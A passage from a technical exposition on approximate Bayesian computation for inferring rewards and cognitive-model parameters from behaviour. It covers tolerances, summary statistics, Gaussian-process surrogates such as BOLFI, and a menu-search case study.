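**Compression.** Observers often reduce both datasets to a few features before comparing them, which can discard information that σ kept. If Alice's observer has a month of commute times, she can compare only their average without losing any information about θ, because the average contains everything the times hold about it. If she compared only their standard deviation, she would get the prior back even with zero tolerance and unlimited simulations. Delays are equally likely and equally long on every road, so the standard deviation has the same distribution for all four values of θ.

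**Tolerance.** The error from accepting near matches depends on how much the likelihood varies among the datasets that count as matches. Suppose that, for every θ, the log-likelihoods of these datasets differ from that of the real one by at most Lε, where ε is the tolerance and L is a constant. Then the ABC posterior is within a factor of exp(2Lε) of the true posterior everywhere. Dimitrakakis and Tziortziotis (2013), in *ABC Reinforcement Learning*, use this assumption to bound the error when inferring an unknown environment from an agent's experience with ABC. Alice's commute violates the assumption because, if she likes the forest, a 30-minute trip has probability 0.9 and a 20-minute trip has probability zero.

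Using a finite number of simulations adds ordinary sampling noise. With 2,800 accepted draws, the estimated probability that Alice likes neither kind of scenery has a standard deviation of about 0.0035 around the correct value of 0.036.

For a fixed number of simulations, reducing the tolerance ε increases the sampling noise, because fewer draws are accepted. Many users choose ε indirectly by keeping, for example, the 1% of simulations closest to the data. Li and Fearnhead show that this method shrinks the tolerance at a suitable rate as the dataset grows. But the method returns a posterior even if the closest 1% look nothing like the data, so the observer should check how large the resulting tolerance is.

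### Why matches become rare

Suppose the observer compares q continuous features and requires all of them to be close. The accepted region is then a small q-dimensional ball around the observed features, with the tolerance ε as its radius, so its volume is proportional to ε^q. With one feature, halving the tolerance halves the acceptance rate, but with ten features it divides the rate by 1,024. This problem is easy to overlook because the discrepancy is a single number. *Modelling extremes using approximate Bayesian Computation* (2014) points out that ABC is in effect estimating a smoothed density in q dimensions, and calls such estimates arguably impractical beyond two dimensions.

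The number of simulations needed follows from balancing two errors. In smooth problems, the tolerance ε causes an error proportional to ε². With n simulations and q features, about nε^q draws are accepted, so the sampling error is proportional to 1/√(nε^q). Setting the two equal gives ε proportional to n^(−1/(q+4)) and a total error proportional to n^(−2/(q+4)). *The Rate of Convergence for Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2013) proves this rate, which is slower than the n^(−1/2) of ordinary Monte Carlo. Halving the error takes 4 times as many simulations with ordinary Monte Carlo, but with ABC it takes about 6 times as many for one feature, 8 for two and 128 for ten.

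Comparing long lists of records one by one is therefore impractical. If each of 200 grid-world records has a 0.02 chance of matching its simulated counterpart, the chance that they all match is about 10⁻³⁴⁰. The observer has to choose a few features to compare instead. *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015) explains that choosing too many forces her to raise the tolerance, while choosing too few lets in parameter values that are very unlikely to have produced the details she left out.

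Li and Fearnhead recommend one feature per parameter. They show that, for large datasets whose features are approximately Gaussian and identify θ, any longer list can be reduced to this length without losing information. Their result supports Fearnhead and Prangle's earlier suggestion to make each feature an estimate of one parameter. To obtain these estimates, the observer can simulate data for many values of θ, fit a regression that predicts θ from a long list of candidate features, and use the predictions as the features for ABC.

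*Asymptotics of approximate Bayesian computation when summary statistics converge at heterogeneous rates* (2023) shows that adding features that become precise quickly as data accumulate doesn't increase the sampling error once there are enough of them. If enough precise features already match, θ must be close to the truth, so the additional ones will nearly match too. But the acceptance rate still falls quickly as the number of parameters grows.

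### Better proposals and corrected samples

Rejection ABC wastes most of its planner runs when the posterior is much narrower than the prior. With three reward parameters and a posterior that covers a tenth of the prior's range for each, only about one draw in a thousand lands in the posterior's region.

Sequential ABC approaches this region in stages. The first round uses the prior and a loose tolerance. In each later round, the algorithm picks one of the values of θ it kept in the previous round, moves it by a small random amount, simulates data, and applies a tighter tolerance. Since the proposals no longer come from the prior, each value it keeps gets a weight

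w(θ) ∝ P(θ) / Σⱼ wⱼ K(θ | θⱼ)

where θⱼ and wⱼ are the values and weights from the previous round, and K is the density of the random move. The denominator is how often the algorithm proposes θ, so the weights correct for proposing some regions more often than the prior would. *Scalable Inference for Markov Processes with Intractable Likelihoods* (2014) notes that large moves explore more widely but usually lower the acceptance rate.

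This wastes fewer simulations when the prior is wide, but the simulator's randomness can still keep its output from matching the data. In the steel example, Sisson and colleagues attribute most of the rejections to the difficulty of hitting exactly 112, which would remain even with perfect proposals. But Li and Fearnhead find that when there is only one feature per parameter, good proposals can keep the sampling error under control as the dataset grows, without more simulations. Methods based on surrogate models go further and use the results of all earlier simulations to choose each new θ.

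Sequential ABC can also take in new data as they arrive. Masini, Viscardi and Baccini (2026) use it this way in *Full Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via LF-IBIS* to learn an environment's dynamics. They say that ABC is still little used in sequential decision-making.

Regression adjustment makes better use of near matches. After an ordinary ABC run, the observer fits a line that predicts θ from the simulated feature s, using only the accepted draws. She then moves each draw along the line to where the feature would equal its observed value:

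θ_adjusted = θ − b (s − s_observed)

Here b is the slope. Suppose θ is the penalty for crossing a swamp, the real trips average 14 steps, and b is 0.5 per step. If an accepted draw has θ = 3 and its simulated trips average 16 steps, the adjustment changes θ to 3 − 0.5 × (16 − 14) = 2. This removes much of the error due to the tolerance if the relationship is close to linear among the accepted draws. It may not be close to linear for reward parameters, because an optimal agent can keep to the same route over a wide range of penalties and then suddenly switch to another.

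### A tolerance as observation error

So far, the tolerance has been a source of error. Wilkinson (2008), in *Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) gives exact results*, shows that ABC also gives the exact posterior for a slightly different model. Suppose the real record x is the simulator's output plus an independent error with density g. For each simulated record x_sim, the observer accepts θ with probability g(x − x_sim)/c, where c is the largest value of g. The overall chance of accepting θ is then

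(1/c) Σ_x_sim g(x − x_sim) P(x_sim | θ)

Apart from the constant c, this is the likelihood of x in the model with the added error, so the accepted values come from that model's exact posterior. An ordinary cut-off at ε corresponds to an error distributed uniformly between −ε and ε. An observer who uses a 10-minute tolerance is therefore reasoning as if her clock could be wrong by up to 10 minutes. If her clock were that inaccurate, she would learn nothing about Alice's preferences from a 30-minute reading.

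Under this interpretation, one can choose the tolerance to match a real measurement error. If commute times vary continuously and Alice rounds them to the nearest five minutes, a tolerance of 2.5 minutes accepts exactly the simulated times that she would have rounded to the recorded time. If the error comes from a stopwatch and follows a known bell curve, g is that curve.

Wilkinson also uses the implied error to explain why, in an earlier comparison, a curved acceptance rule gave more accurate results than a sharp cut-off at the same ε. The curved rule's implied error had only 60% of the variance of the cut-off's, so the curved rule was in effect using a tighter tolerance.

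The interpretation is less convincing when the error is meant to cover the ways people fall short of the model. Wilkinson's theorem requires the error to be independent of the simulator's output, but a commuter who misses a turning usually arrives later, by an amount that depends on her route and so on her rewards. Mistakes like this belong in the simulated policy, for instance as softmax choices. Wilkinson says he knows of no guidance on modelling this kind of error for simulators that are already random.

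A tolerance on a whole dataset also allows for a different kind of error than a tolerance on each record. If the observer compares the average of 200 commutes and accepts a difference of 5 minutes, she is allowing for a single error that shifts the average. A clock that always runs slow could cause such a shift, but independent stopwatch errors would mostly cancel. Her posterior will stay too wide however many commutes she records, unless she reduces the tolerance as the dataset grows.

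Even when the observer knows the true error distribution, using it may take too much computation. In a toy model in *Generalized Posteriors in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2020), a pseudo-marginal sampler that used the true error distribution produced the equivalent of 2,723 independent samples, while an ABC sampler with a looser criterion produced more than 11,080. The looser sampler is better only if its approximation error is small compared with the sampling noise it removes.

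### Choosing a discrepancy

When there are several features, the discrepancy has to put them on the same scale. If it adds a difference in minutes to a difference in the number of turnings, switching from minutes to seconds makes the turnings almost irrelevant. A common remedy is to divide each difference by that feature's typical variation across simulations.

Knowledge of the task can largely determine the choice of discrepancy. Felip, Gonzalez-Aguirre and Nachman (2022), in *Intuitive & Efficient Human-robot Collaboration via Real-time Approximate Bayesian Inference*, infer which point on a table a person is reaching for, so that a robot can keep out of the way. Their simulator moves a model arm towards a candidate target, and the discrepancy is the squared distance between the simulated and observed hand positions over a recent time window. A short window responds quickly when the person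 changes direction but is more sensitive to noise. They considered more elaborate measures of the distance between curves, but these took too long to compute for a robot that must react immediately.

Wilkinson advises comparing only the aspects of the data that the simulator should be able to reproduce. A feature can change the posterior a great deal even if the observer learns nothing true about θ from it. For example, if a commuting model doesn't describe when Alice leaves home, the discrepancy should not include departure times.

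The discrepancy can also be based on prediction error. In their grid world, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski measured how far the simulated trip lengths were from the real ones for each starting cell, and used the logarithm of the average error. The logarithm preserves the ranking of simulations and makes the discrepancy easier to model statistically. With this discrepancy, ABC recovered the terrain penalties about as accurately as the exact likelihood and the Monte Carlo estimate did, with no statistically significant differences between the three methods over 30 runs. This is good evidence for the point estimates, but the paper compared the posteriors' shapes only in plotted examples.

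Measuring prediction error trip by trip can favour the wrong parameters. Suppose a commuter's trips take 20 minutes half the time and 40 minutes the other half. If each simulated trip is paired with a random real one, a simulator that reproduces this distribution perfectly has an average squared error of 200, while one that always predicts 30 minutes has an average of 100. Comparing the means and spreads of the simulated and real trips, as the menu study does with its data, avoids this problem. The scoring rules used by some alternatives to ABC also avoid it.

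In *Likelihood-free inference via classification*, Gutmann, Dutta and colleagues (2014) use a classifier to find the relevant differences between the real and simulated data. For each θ, they label the real records 0 and the simulated ones 1, train a classifier on part of the combined data, and measure its accuracy on the rest. They do this five times, holding out a different part each time, and use the average accuracy as the discrepancy. An accuracy of 100% means the two datasets are easy to tell apart, while 50% means the classifier does no better than guessing.

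With equal numbers of real and simulated records, the best possible classifier has an expected accuracy of

(1 + TV) / 2

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. Suppose the real Alice likes the forest and the simulated one likes neither kind of scenery. The best rule labels every 20-minute commute as simulated and all others as real. It is right about every real commute and 90% of the simulated ones, so its accuracy is 95%. If the simulated Alice likes only the sea, her commute times have the same distribution as the real ones and no classifier can beat 50%.

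Gutmann and colleagues tested the method on a model of bacterial infections in 29 child care centres in Oslo. It gave posteriors similar to those from four features that epidemiologists had chosen, in about the same computing time. When they kept only two of the four features, the posteriors for two of the three parameters got worse, and adding the classifier restored them.

The classifier has to be flexible enough for the data. For one kind of time series, a linear classifier's accuracy stayed at 50% for every value of θ because it couldn't detect the correlation between successive observations, so the ABC posterior would have been close to the prior. Gutmann and colleagues suggest simulating data from two very different values of θ and checking that the classifier can tell the two datasets apart. The classifier also needs enough records to train on, so the method can't be used with a single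 commute.

### Synthetic likelihood

Synthetic likelihood, which Li and Fearnhead credit to a 2010 paper by Wood, uses neither a discrepancy nor a tolerance. For each θ, the observer simulates many datasets and computes the same list of features for each one. She then fits a Gaussian distribution to these lists and uses its density at the observed features as the likelihood:

P(s_observed | θ) ≈ N(s_observed; m(θ), C(θ))

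Here m(θ) and C(θ) are the mean and covariance of the simulated features. The covariance accounts for the features' different scales and correlations. No simulated dataset has to come close to the real one, because the Gaussian formula gives a density for any feature values. The method can therefore handle more features than rejection ABC, although estimating the covariance requires more simulated datasets than features, preferably many more.

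The drawback is the Gaussian assumption. Alice's commute takes 21 minutes on average if she likes neither kind of scenery and 31 minutes otherwise, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes in both cases. A 30-minute trip is therefore three standard deviations above the mean if she likes neither, and the fitted Gaussians give that hypothesis a posterior probability of 0.004 instead of 0.036. The error arises because they don't capture the pattern of rare but long delays. For averages over many trips, the assumption is usually much safer, at least for values not too far from the mean.

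With rejection ABC, the observer runs the planner for each θ and then simulates only one dataset. When planning takes far more computation than simulating, it makes sense to simulate many datasets from each policy. Synthetic likelihood does this by design. ABC can do it too, by weighting each θ by the fraction of its datasets that fall within the tolerance, which estimates P(δ ≤ ε | θ).

### Matching feature expectations

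ABC also extends one of the older approaches to IRL. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng proposed finding a policy that matches the expert's feature expectations, the average discounted totals of certain features along a path:

μ = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

The vector φ(s) lists the features of state s, such as whether it is in a forest. If the reward is a weighted sum of these features, R(s) = θ · φ(s), then the expected total reward of a policy is θ · μ, where μ is the expected sum of φ(s) over the states the policy visits. A policy with the same μ as the expert therefore has the same expected total reward, whatever θ is.

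ABC can use feature expectations by taking the distance between the real and simulated values of μ as the discrepancy. The observer keeps the values of θ whose optimal policies produce behaviour similar to the expert's, which gives her a distribution over rewards instead of a single policy to imitate. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski describe ABC as "IRL through imitation learning" and note that it can match any feature of behaviour that σ preserves. The reward need not be a weighted sum of those features.

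The average length of a trip is a feature expectation, with φ equal to 1 at every step and γ = 1. But matching it guarantees equal reward only if the reward depends on nothing else. Someone who took the coast road every day would have the same commute times as a forest lover, but under the forest lover's rewards each trip would be worth −3 instead of −1.

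## Surrogate models for expensive simulations

In reward inference, unlike most simulation problems, every new parameter value needs its own planner run, which can take hours. *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues, 2017) used people's search times to fit a model of how they search a computer menu. For each parameter value θ, the program took six hours to train a policy on 20 million practice episodes and then simulate 10,000 episodes with it.

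At that rate, a thousand draws would take one processor 250 days, and rejection ABC usually needs far more than a thousand. The observer has time to run the planner for perhaps a few hundred values of θ. She can fit a fast statistical model, called a surrogate, to the results and use it to predict the result for every other θ. This works if similar rewards lead to similar results, because each run then also gives information about nearby values of θ.

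### Gaussian processes and Bayesian optimisation

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Let f(θ) be the number the observer wants to predict, such as the average log discrepancy between simulated and real data. Before any simulations, the values of f at any set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution, with mean m(θ) and a covariance that shrinks with distance:

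k(θ, θ′) = σ_f² exp(−Σⱼ (θⱼ − θ′ⱼ)² / λⱼ²)

Here σ_f² is the variance of f around its mean, and the length scale λⱼ controls how far parameter j has to move before the values of f become nearly unrelated. Each simulation returns f(θ) plus random noise with variance σ_n². After t simulations, the prediction at any θ has mean and variance

μ(θ) = m(θ) + k(θ)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m)

v(θ) = k(θ, θ) − k(θ)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(θ)

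The vector y holds the t results, m their prior means, and k(θ) their covariances with f(θ). The matrix K holds the covariances among the simulated points, with σ_n² added along the diagonal. The prediction moves towards the result and its variance shrinks near a simulated point, while both stay at their prior values far from all simulated points.

Bayesian optimisation uses these predictions to decide where to simulate next. A common rule picks the θ with the smallest lower confidence bound:

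A(θ) = μ(θ) − η √v(θ)

The bound is low where the surrogate predicts a small discrepancy or is very uncertain, and the multiplier η sets the balance between the two. In a simple example, the only unknown is the penalty for crossing a swamp. The prior mean of the log discrepancy is 2, σ_f² is 1 and σ_n² is 0.25, and one simulation has returned a value of 1.

| Distance from the simulated penalty | Predicted mean | Standard deviation | Lower confidence bound, η = 2 |
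|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 1 length scale | 1.71 | 0.94 | −0.18 |
| 3 length scales | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The observer runs the next simulation roughly one length scale away from the first, where a low discrepancy is still plausible and she learns more than she would by repeating the first simulation.

Gutmann and Corander (2015), in *Bayesian Optimization for Likelihood-Free Inference of Simulator-Based Statistical Models*, combined this search with ABC in a method called BOLFI. Their multiplier grows slowly, and with two parameters it rises from about 5.0 after 20 simulations to 6.2 after 200. They found that always simulating at the exact minimum of the bound could produce tight clusters of points, so they added a random displacement to each choice. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues kept the multiplier η at 1, which favours low predictions over exploration, but drew one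 θ in ten from the prior.

On the model of infections in child care centres, sequential ABC needed about 2.2 million simulations, which took 4.5 days on 200 processor cores. BOLFI used 1,000 simulations and took about an hour and a half on a desktop computer, 93% of it spent on the simulations. Its posterior means soon matched those of sequential ABC, but its 95% intervals were wider. Gutmann and Corander attribute this to the search, which concentrates on the best-fitting values and explores the tails poorly. They suggest that a more exact method could draw its proposals from the wide posterior.

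### Putting the planner in the loop

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski adapted BOLFI to rewards. Their Algorithm 1 also works with the exact likelihood and the Monte Carlo estimate. The observer first chooses a bounded region that should contain nearly all of the likelihood, and the algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Choose θ by the lower confidence bound.
2. Train a policy for θ.
3. Compute the exact log-likelihood of the records, or simulate paths with the policy.
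4. If there are simulated paths, use them to estimate the log-likelihood, or pass them through σ and compute the discrepancy.
5. Add θ and the result to the data and refit the Gaussian process.

The goal is a high log-likelihood, so the rule in step 1 applies to its negative. In the grid-world experiments, the program chose ten values of θ at a time, with a penalty that kept them apart, so the planner could run on all ten in parallel.

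After the last planner run, the observer converts the surrogate into a likelihood. If it models the log-likelihood, she can read the likelihood off its mean. If it models a discrepancy, she computes

L(θ) = Φ((ε − μ(θ)) / s(θ))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian and s(θ) is the standard deviation of the discrepancy of a new simulated dataset. This is the surrogate's estimate of P(δ ≤ ε | θ), the quantity that rejection ABC estimates by counting matches. Multiplying it by the prior gives the approximate posterior, up to a constant.

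Once the surrogate is fitted, evaluating the posterior at another θ takes a few matrix operations and no planning, so Kangasrääsiö and Kaski could run an ordinary MCMC sampler for 10,000 steps. On a 9 × 9 grid, the 200 planner runs used to fit the surrogate took 3.6 million training episodes. Running the planner at every MCMC step would have taken 180 million.

### What sets the width of the posterior

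Kangasrääsiö and Kaski set the tolerance ε to the lowest mean discrepancy that the surrogate predicts for any θ, because they reason that this is the closest fit the model can achieve. At that θ, the formula gives Φ(0) = 0.5. If s is the same everywhere, the formula gives Φ(−1) = 0.16, or 32% of the peak, for a θ whose predicted discrepancy is one standard deviation higher, and 5% of the peak for one that is two standard deviations higher.

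The width of the posterior therefore depends on s, the estimated standard deviation. When the predicted discrepancy rises quadratically from its minimum, the width is proportional to √s, so doubling s widens the posterior by 41% even though the real data are the same.

In Gutmann and Corander's version, s² is v(θ) + σ_n². The first term is the surrogate's uncertainty about the average discrepancy, which shrinks with more planner runs. The second is the random variation between datasets simulated with the same θ, which depends on how many episodes each dataset contains. If an observer has 200 real records and simulates 200 episodes for each θ, σ_n² reflects how much datasets of 200 records vary. If she simulates 20,000 episodes instead, the discrepancy hardly varies between simulations. Given enough planner runs, s then approaches zero and the posterior concentrates on the θ with the lowest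 discrepancy, although 200 records could never justify that much certainty. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues avoided this by computing the discrepancy from only 2,500 of their 10,000 simulated episodes, so that the real and simulated datasets had similar sizes.

A standard Gaussian process also assumes the same noise variance at every θ. Trips through rough terrain may vary more than trips along a road, and a single σ_n² is then too small for some rewards and too large for others. Modelling the logarithm of the discrepancy can help, because the noise often grows with the discrepancy. Another weakness is that, once the noise and length scales are fixed, v(θ) depends only on where the simulations were run, not on their results. Gutmann and Corander point out that v(θ) shrinks around a cluster of simulations even if their results disagree more than expected. They suggest replacing the Gaussian process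 with a Student's t process, whose variance also depends on the results.

The tolerance matters about as much as the noise. For the child care centres, Gutmann and Corander set ε so that a simulation at the best θ would fall below it only 5% of the time. A θ one standard deviation worse then gets 8% of the peak likelihood instead of 32%. Both tolerances are relative to the best fit the surrogate has found, so the observer has to look at the size of the discrepancy itself to tell whether even the best θ fits badly.

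### An uncertain log-likelihood

With the exact and Monte Carlo methods, the surrogate models the log-likelihood, and Algorithm 1 uses the surrogate's mean as the log-likelihood's value. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski found that in practice this often made the likelihood unrealistically narrow, because it ignored the remaining uncertainty about the log-likelihood surface. A log-likelihood summed over 200 records can vary by hundreds across the parameter range. An error of 3 is small on that scale but changes the likelihood by a factor of about 20.

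To remedy this, they drew a random function from the Gaussian process at each step of the sampler and used the difference between its values at the current and proposed θ to decide whether to move. Suppose the surrogate predicts that one θ has a log-likelihood 4 higher than another, with a standard deviation of 3 on the difference. If these are the only two candidates and have equal prior probability, using the mean difference gives the worse θ a posterior probability of e⁻⁴/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 1.8%. With a new random difference at every step, the sampler spends about 15% of its time at the worse θ.

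This is a heuristic, and it resembles re-estimating a noisy likelihood at every step in pseudo-marginal MCMC, where the re-estimation generally gives the wrong distribution. A more principled calculation would draw many functions, compute the posterior under each, and average those posteriors. In this example that gives about 13%, so the heuristic is a little off but much closer than using the surrogate's mean. The ABC version doesn't need the correction because v(θ) is already part of s.

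### Accuracy on the grid world

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski tested the whole procedure on their grid world, where the observer sees only the starting cell and the number of steps to the goal. They inferred the rewards for entering two or three kinds of terrain, each reward between −1 and 0. The true values were −0.33 and −0.67 for two kinds, and −0.25, −0.5 and −0.75 for three. They fitted the surrogate to 200 evaluations for two kinds and 600 for three.

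They repeated each comparison 30 times and measured two kinds of error. The first was the root-mean-square difference between the true rewards and the mean of the inferred likelihood. They used the mean rather than the peak because some likelihoods were broad and the mean was more stable in early trials. The second was the difference between the predicted trip lengths and those in a fresh dataset, averaged over starting cells. The baseline was a uniform random guess at the rewards.

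The exact likelihood, the Monte Carlo estimate and ABC were about equally accurate, and all did better than random guessing on both measures. The two approximate methods also recovered the rewards reliably on grids with too many paths to enumerate. On these grids, prediction errors grew steadily with grid size.

Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, however. Guessing two rewards at random gives a root-mean-square error of about 0.34, but a method that learned nothing from the data would have an error of only 0.17, because its likelihood would be flat, with its mean in the middle of the range at (−0.5, −0.5). The plotted likelihoods are better evidence that the methods learn something. In some runs they narrow both rewards to a small range, while in others they leave a ridge of combinations that fit about equally well.

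The agreement between the three methods is also limited evidence. Even a paired comparison of 30 runs reliably detects only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. All three methods used a Gaussian process, including the one based on the exact likelihood, so comparing them would not reveal an error that the surrogate caused in all three. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski also used the same true rewards in every run, partly to make them easier to identify. Rewards close to each other or to the edge of the range might be harder to recover.

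### Sudden switches and multiple behaviours

Kangasrääsiö and colleagues note that BOLFI is justified when small changes in θ don't cause large changes in the discrepancy. Optimal behaviour can violate this condition. If Alice gets no pleasure from the sea and her pleasure in the forest can be any number F, she takes the direct road when F is below 1 and the forest road when it is above 1, so her usual commute time jumps from 20 to 30 minutes at F = 1. A smooth surrogate turns this jump into a slope, which gives too much likelihood to values on one side of the switch and too little to values on the other.

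The problem is milder when the data combine many situations. On the grid, agents starting from different cells switch routes at different penalties, so the average discrepancy changes more gradually. The observer can also choose a covariance function that allows rougher surfaces, as Kangasrääsiö and colleagues did.

A more serious failure occurs when the same θ can produce several distinct behaviours. Suppose that under rewards A the planner finds either of two nearly equal routes. Half the time the simulated trip matches the recorded one exactly, and otherwise it is 6 steps too long. Under rewards B, the trip is always 2 steps too long. A Gaussian surrogate summarises A by a mean discrepancy of 3 and a standard deviation of 3, and B by a mean of 2. If these are the only candidates, the tolerance is 2. With s = 3 for both, the surrogate gives A a likelihood of 0.37 and B a likelihood of 0.5.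 The true likelihoods, which are the probabilities of reproducing the recorded trip exactly, are 0.5 for A and 0 for B. The search worsens this error because it runs more simulations near B.

This can happen with real planners. When Kangasrääsiö and colleagues retrained the same menu model several times, it learned different search patterns. They concluded that several strategies were probably almost equally good, and that Q-learning learned different ones because it had only finitely many training episodes. Simulating more episodes with a given policy would not average out this variation, because the variation arises during training.

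### Deep Gaussian processes

Aushev, Heinonen and colleagues (2021), in *Likelihood-Free Inference with Deep Gaussian Processes*, replaced BOLFI's surrogate with one that can represent several behaviours. A deep Gaussian process uses the output of one Gaussian process as the input of another. Their version also adds a random input w, drawn from a standard Gaussian:

discrepancy = f(g(θ, w)) + noise

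For a fixed θ, different values of w can give quite different discrepancies, so the predictions can form two or more clusters. This model has no exact fitting formula, so Aushev and colleagues used variational inference.

The mean and variance of all the predictions would hide the clusters again. Aushev and colleagues therefore sample predictions for each θ, keep the lowest 30%, and use only their mean and variance in the lower confidence bound and the likelihood formula. In the example above, the lowest 30% of the predictions for rewards A are all close to zero, which shows that A can reproduce the record. But the rule discards information about how often A does so. Rewards that reproduce the record half the time look the same as rewards that always do, although their true likelihoods differ by a factor of two.

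They tested the method on a navigation problem in which an agent crosses a map to reach a goal. The map had tiles of five colours, and the unknown parameters θ were the rewards for the colours, each with a uniform prior between −20 and 0. For each θ, the program trained a Q-learning agent for 8,000 episodes in a world without accidents, then sampled five trajectories in a world where the agent could slip into a neighbouring cell. The same rewards could produce different trajectories because of slips or differences between training runs. The observer saw the number of turns, the number of steps and the total reward of each trajectory. Seeing the total reward makes the problem easier than Alice's, since someone timing a commuter doesn't see how much reward she collects.

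Each method used 200 simulations, 100 of them at parameter values drawn from the prior. Aushev and colleagues repeated the experiment 1,000 times and compared each result with a reference posterior from rejection ABC, which used 100 million simulations and kept the closest 0.1%. They measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The table gives 95% intervals for this distance, divided by the smallest value found in each problem. The second problem is a model of tuberculosis transmission with four parameters. The mixture density network is a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over θ.

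| Method | Simulations | Navigation | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 200 | 1.67–1.70 | 1.23–1.25 |
| Two-layer Gaussian process, no random input | 200 | 1.33–1.35 | 1.51–1.59 |
| Two-layer Gaussian process with random input | 200 | 1.24–1.29 | 1.51–1.61 |
| Mixture density network | 200 | 1.80–1.83 | 1.38–1.40 |
| Mixture density network | 1,000 | 1.80–1.84 | 1.38–1.40 |

On the navigation problem, the deep surrogate with the random input reduced the distance by about a quarter compared with the ordinary Gaussian process. It also beat the neural network, even when the network had five times as many simulations. Aushev and colleagues attribute the reduction to the surrogate's ability to represent several modes. However, a version with two layers and no random input achieved about four fifths of the reduction, which suggests that other kinds of flexibility mattered more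 here.

The extra flexibility can reduce accuracy when the problem doesn't need it. On the tuberculosis model, where the discrepancy had no visible separate modes, the ordinary Gaussian process came closest to the reference. Aushev and colleagues recommend deep surrogates for complicated discrepancy distributions. To check for such distributions beforehand, one can retrain the planner several times at the same θ and see whether the discrepancies form clusters.

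### How many parameters are feasible?

Every additional parameter enlarges the space that the planner runs have to cover. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues used 100 evaluations for one parameter, 200 for two, 400 for three and 600 for four. The 600 evaluations took 37 hours on 100 processors. A grid with ten values per parameter would take 10,000 evaluations for four parameters and 100,000 for five. Bayesian optimisation avoids most of these evaluations by concentrating on the promising region, but finding that region gets harder as the number of parameters grows, and so does minimising the lower confidence bound.

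More evaluations also slow down the surrogate. Fitting a Gaussian process to t results requires inverting a t × t matrix, which takes on the order of t³ operations. Gutmann and Corander put the practical limit at a few thousand results. Sparse Gaussian processes summarise the data with m representative points, which reduces the number of operations to the order of tm². With 10,000 results and the 50 points that Aushev and colleagues used, tm² is 40,000 times smaller than t³. This removes the limit on the surrogate, but the planner still has to run 10,000 times.

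Another approach is to assume that the discrepancy is close to a sum of functions that each depend on only a few parameters, or that it varies mainly along a few directions. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski suggest looking for such a low-dimensional subspace. How much this helps depends on the task. If only the ratios between ten terrain penalties affect behaviour, for example, nine directions still matter.

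The planner runs can also take less computation. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski propose starting each one from the policy for a nearby θ, as PolicyWalk does, instead of learning from scratch. If the planner stops early, it may keep the route from that policy even where another has become slightly better, so the results would depend on the order in which the search visited the parameters. A single policy that takes θ as an input would avoid separate training runs.

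## A case study with menu search times

The menu study, whose planner runs took six hours each, applied these methods to data from real people. Participants saw a word and had to find it in a drop-down menu as fast as they could. The researchers used only the search times to infer how long each glance lasted, how long it took to make a selection, and how often people remembered the menu. An eye tracker had also recorded where participants looked, so we can compare some of the inferences with direct measurements.

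### A simulated person searching a menu

Chen, Bailly and colleagues built the original model in *The Emergence of Interactive Behaviour* (2015). In earlier models of menu search, the modeller had to write down the possible strategies, such as reading from top to bottom. Chen and colleagues specified only the rewards and the limits of eyesight, and used Q-learning to find a strategy.

The simulated user knows the target word but has never seen the menu. Looking at an item reveals its semantic relevance, or how closely it relates to the target. With probability 0.95, the user also learns whether the item's length matches the target's, and with probability 0.89 it learns the same for the items directly above and below. The state contains everything the user has seen so far and where it is looking. Relevance helps because many menus group related items together. If the first item of a group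 is unrelated to the target, the user can skip to the next group.

In an eight-item menu, the user has ten possible actions: look at any item, select the current one, or quit because the target seems to be missing. A correct ending earns 10,000 points, a wrong one loses 10,000, and every millisecond subtracts one point. Each look takes 400 milliseconds (a value from the literature) plus the time to move the eyes to the item. An eye movement of A degrees takes 37 + 2.7A milliseconds, which is about 40 for jumps within a short menu. A user who finds and selects the target on the third look scores 10,000 − 3 × 440 = 8,680. Accuracy affects the score far more than speed does, and after training the simulated user was right 99% of the time.

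The transition rule exists only as a program because the simulated user can't see the whole menu. What it learns from looking at the fifth item depends on which menu it is facing. The probability of the next state is therefore a sum over all complete menus m:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_m P(s′ | s, a, m) P(m | s)

The program generates a complete menu at the start of the episode and reveals parts of it as the user looks around, so it doesn't have to compute P(m | s), the probability of each menu given the items seen so far.

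### Time costs and abilities

Kangasrääsiö and colleagues inferred up to four parameters of this model. Two are amounts of time, so they enter the reward through the time penalty. The fixation duration is the length of one look, and the selection delay is the extra time needed to select an item. The other two describe the user's abilities. The recall probability is the chance that the user remembers the whole menu on first look, and the peripheral vision probability is the chance of perceiving the relevance of a neighbouring item.

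None of these parameters describes a preference the way Alice's pleasure in the forest does. The 10,000-point rewards determine how much the user cares about accuracy compared with speed, and the researchers kept them fixed.

The time parameters are also easier to infer than Alice's preferences. Her preferences can affect the length of her commute only by changing her route, but a longer fixation duration increases the search time even if the user looks at the same items. The selection delay probably has almost no effect on the strategy, since a delay of at most one second is small compared with the 20,000 points between a right and a wrong ending. It still affects the data because it adds to the time of every selection.

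A simple approximation is useful for checking the results:

search time ≈ number of looks × (fixation duration + 40 ms) + selection delay

The delay applies only when the target is present, because quitting takes no time in the model.

### Fitting one parameter

The data came from an experiment that Bailly, Oulasvirta and colleagues (2014) reported in *Model of Visual Search and Selection Time in Linear Menus*. Twenty-one participants searched the same menus repeatedly, clicking on a named item or pressing the space bar if it was missing. At first they took a long time to decide that a target was missing, but by the last block they did so very quickly. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues used the data for eight-item menus, in which the target was missing about 10% of the time. They fitted the search times and checked the results against the eye-tracking data.

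In their first study, they inferred only the fixation duration, using ABC with a surrogate model. The prior was a Gaussian with a mean of 300 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 100, cut off at 0 and 600. The discrepancy was proportional to

(difference in mean times)² + |difference in standard deviations|

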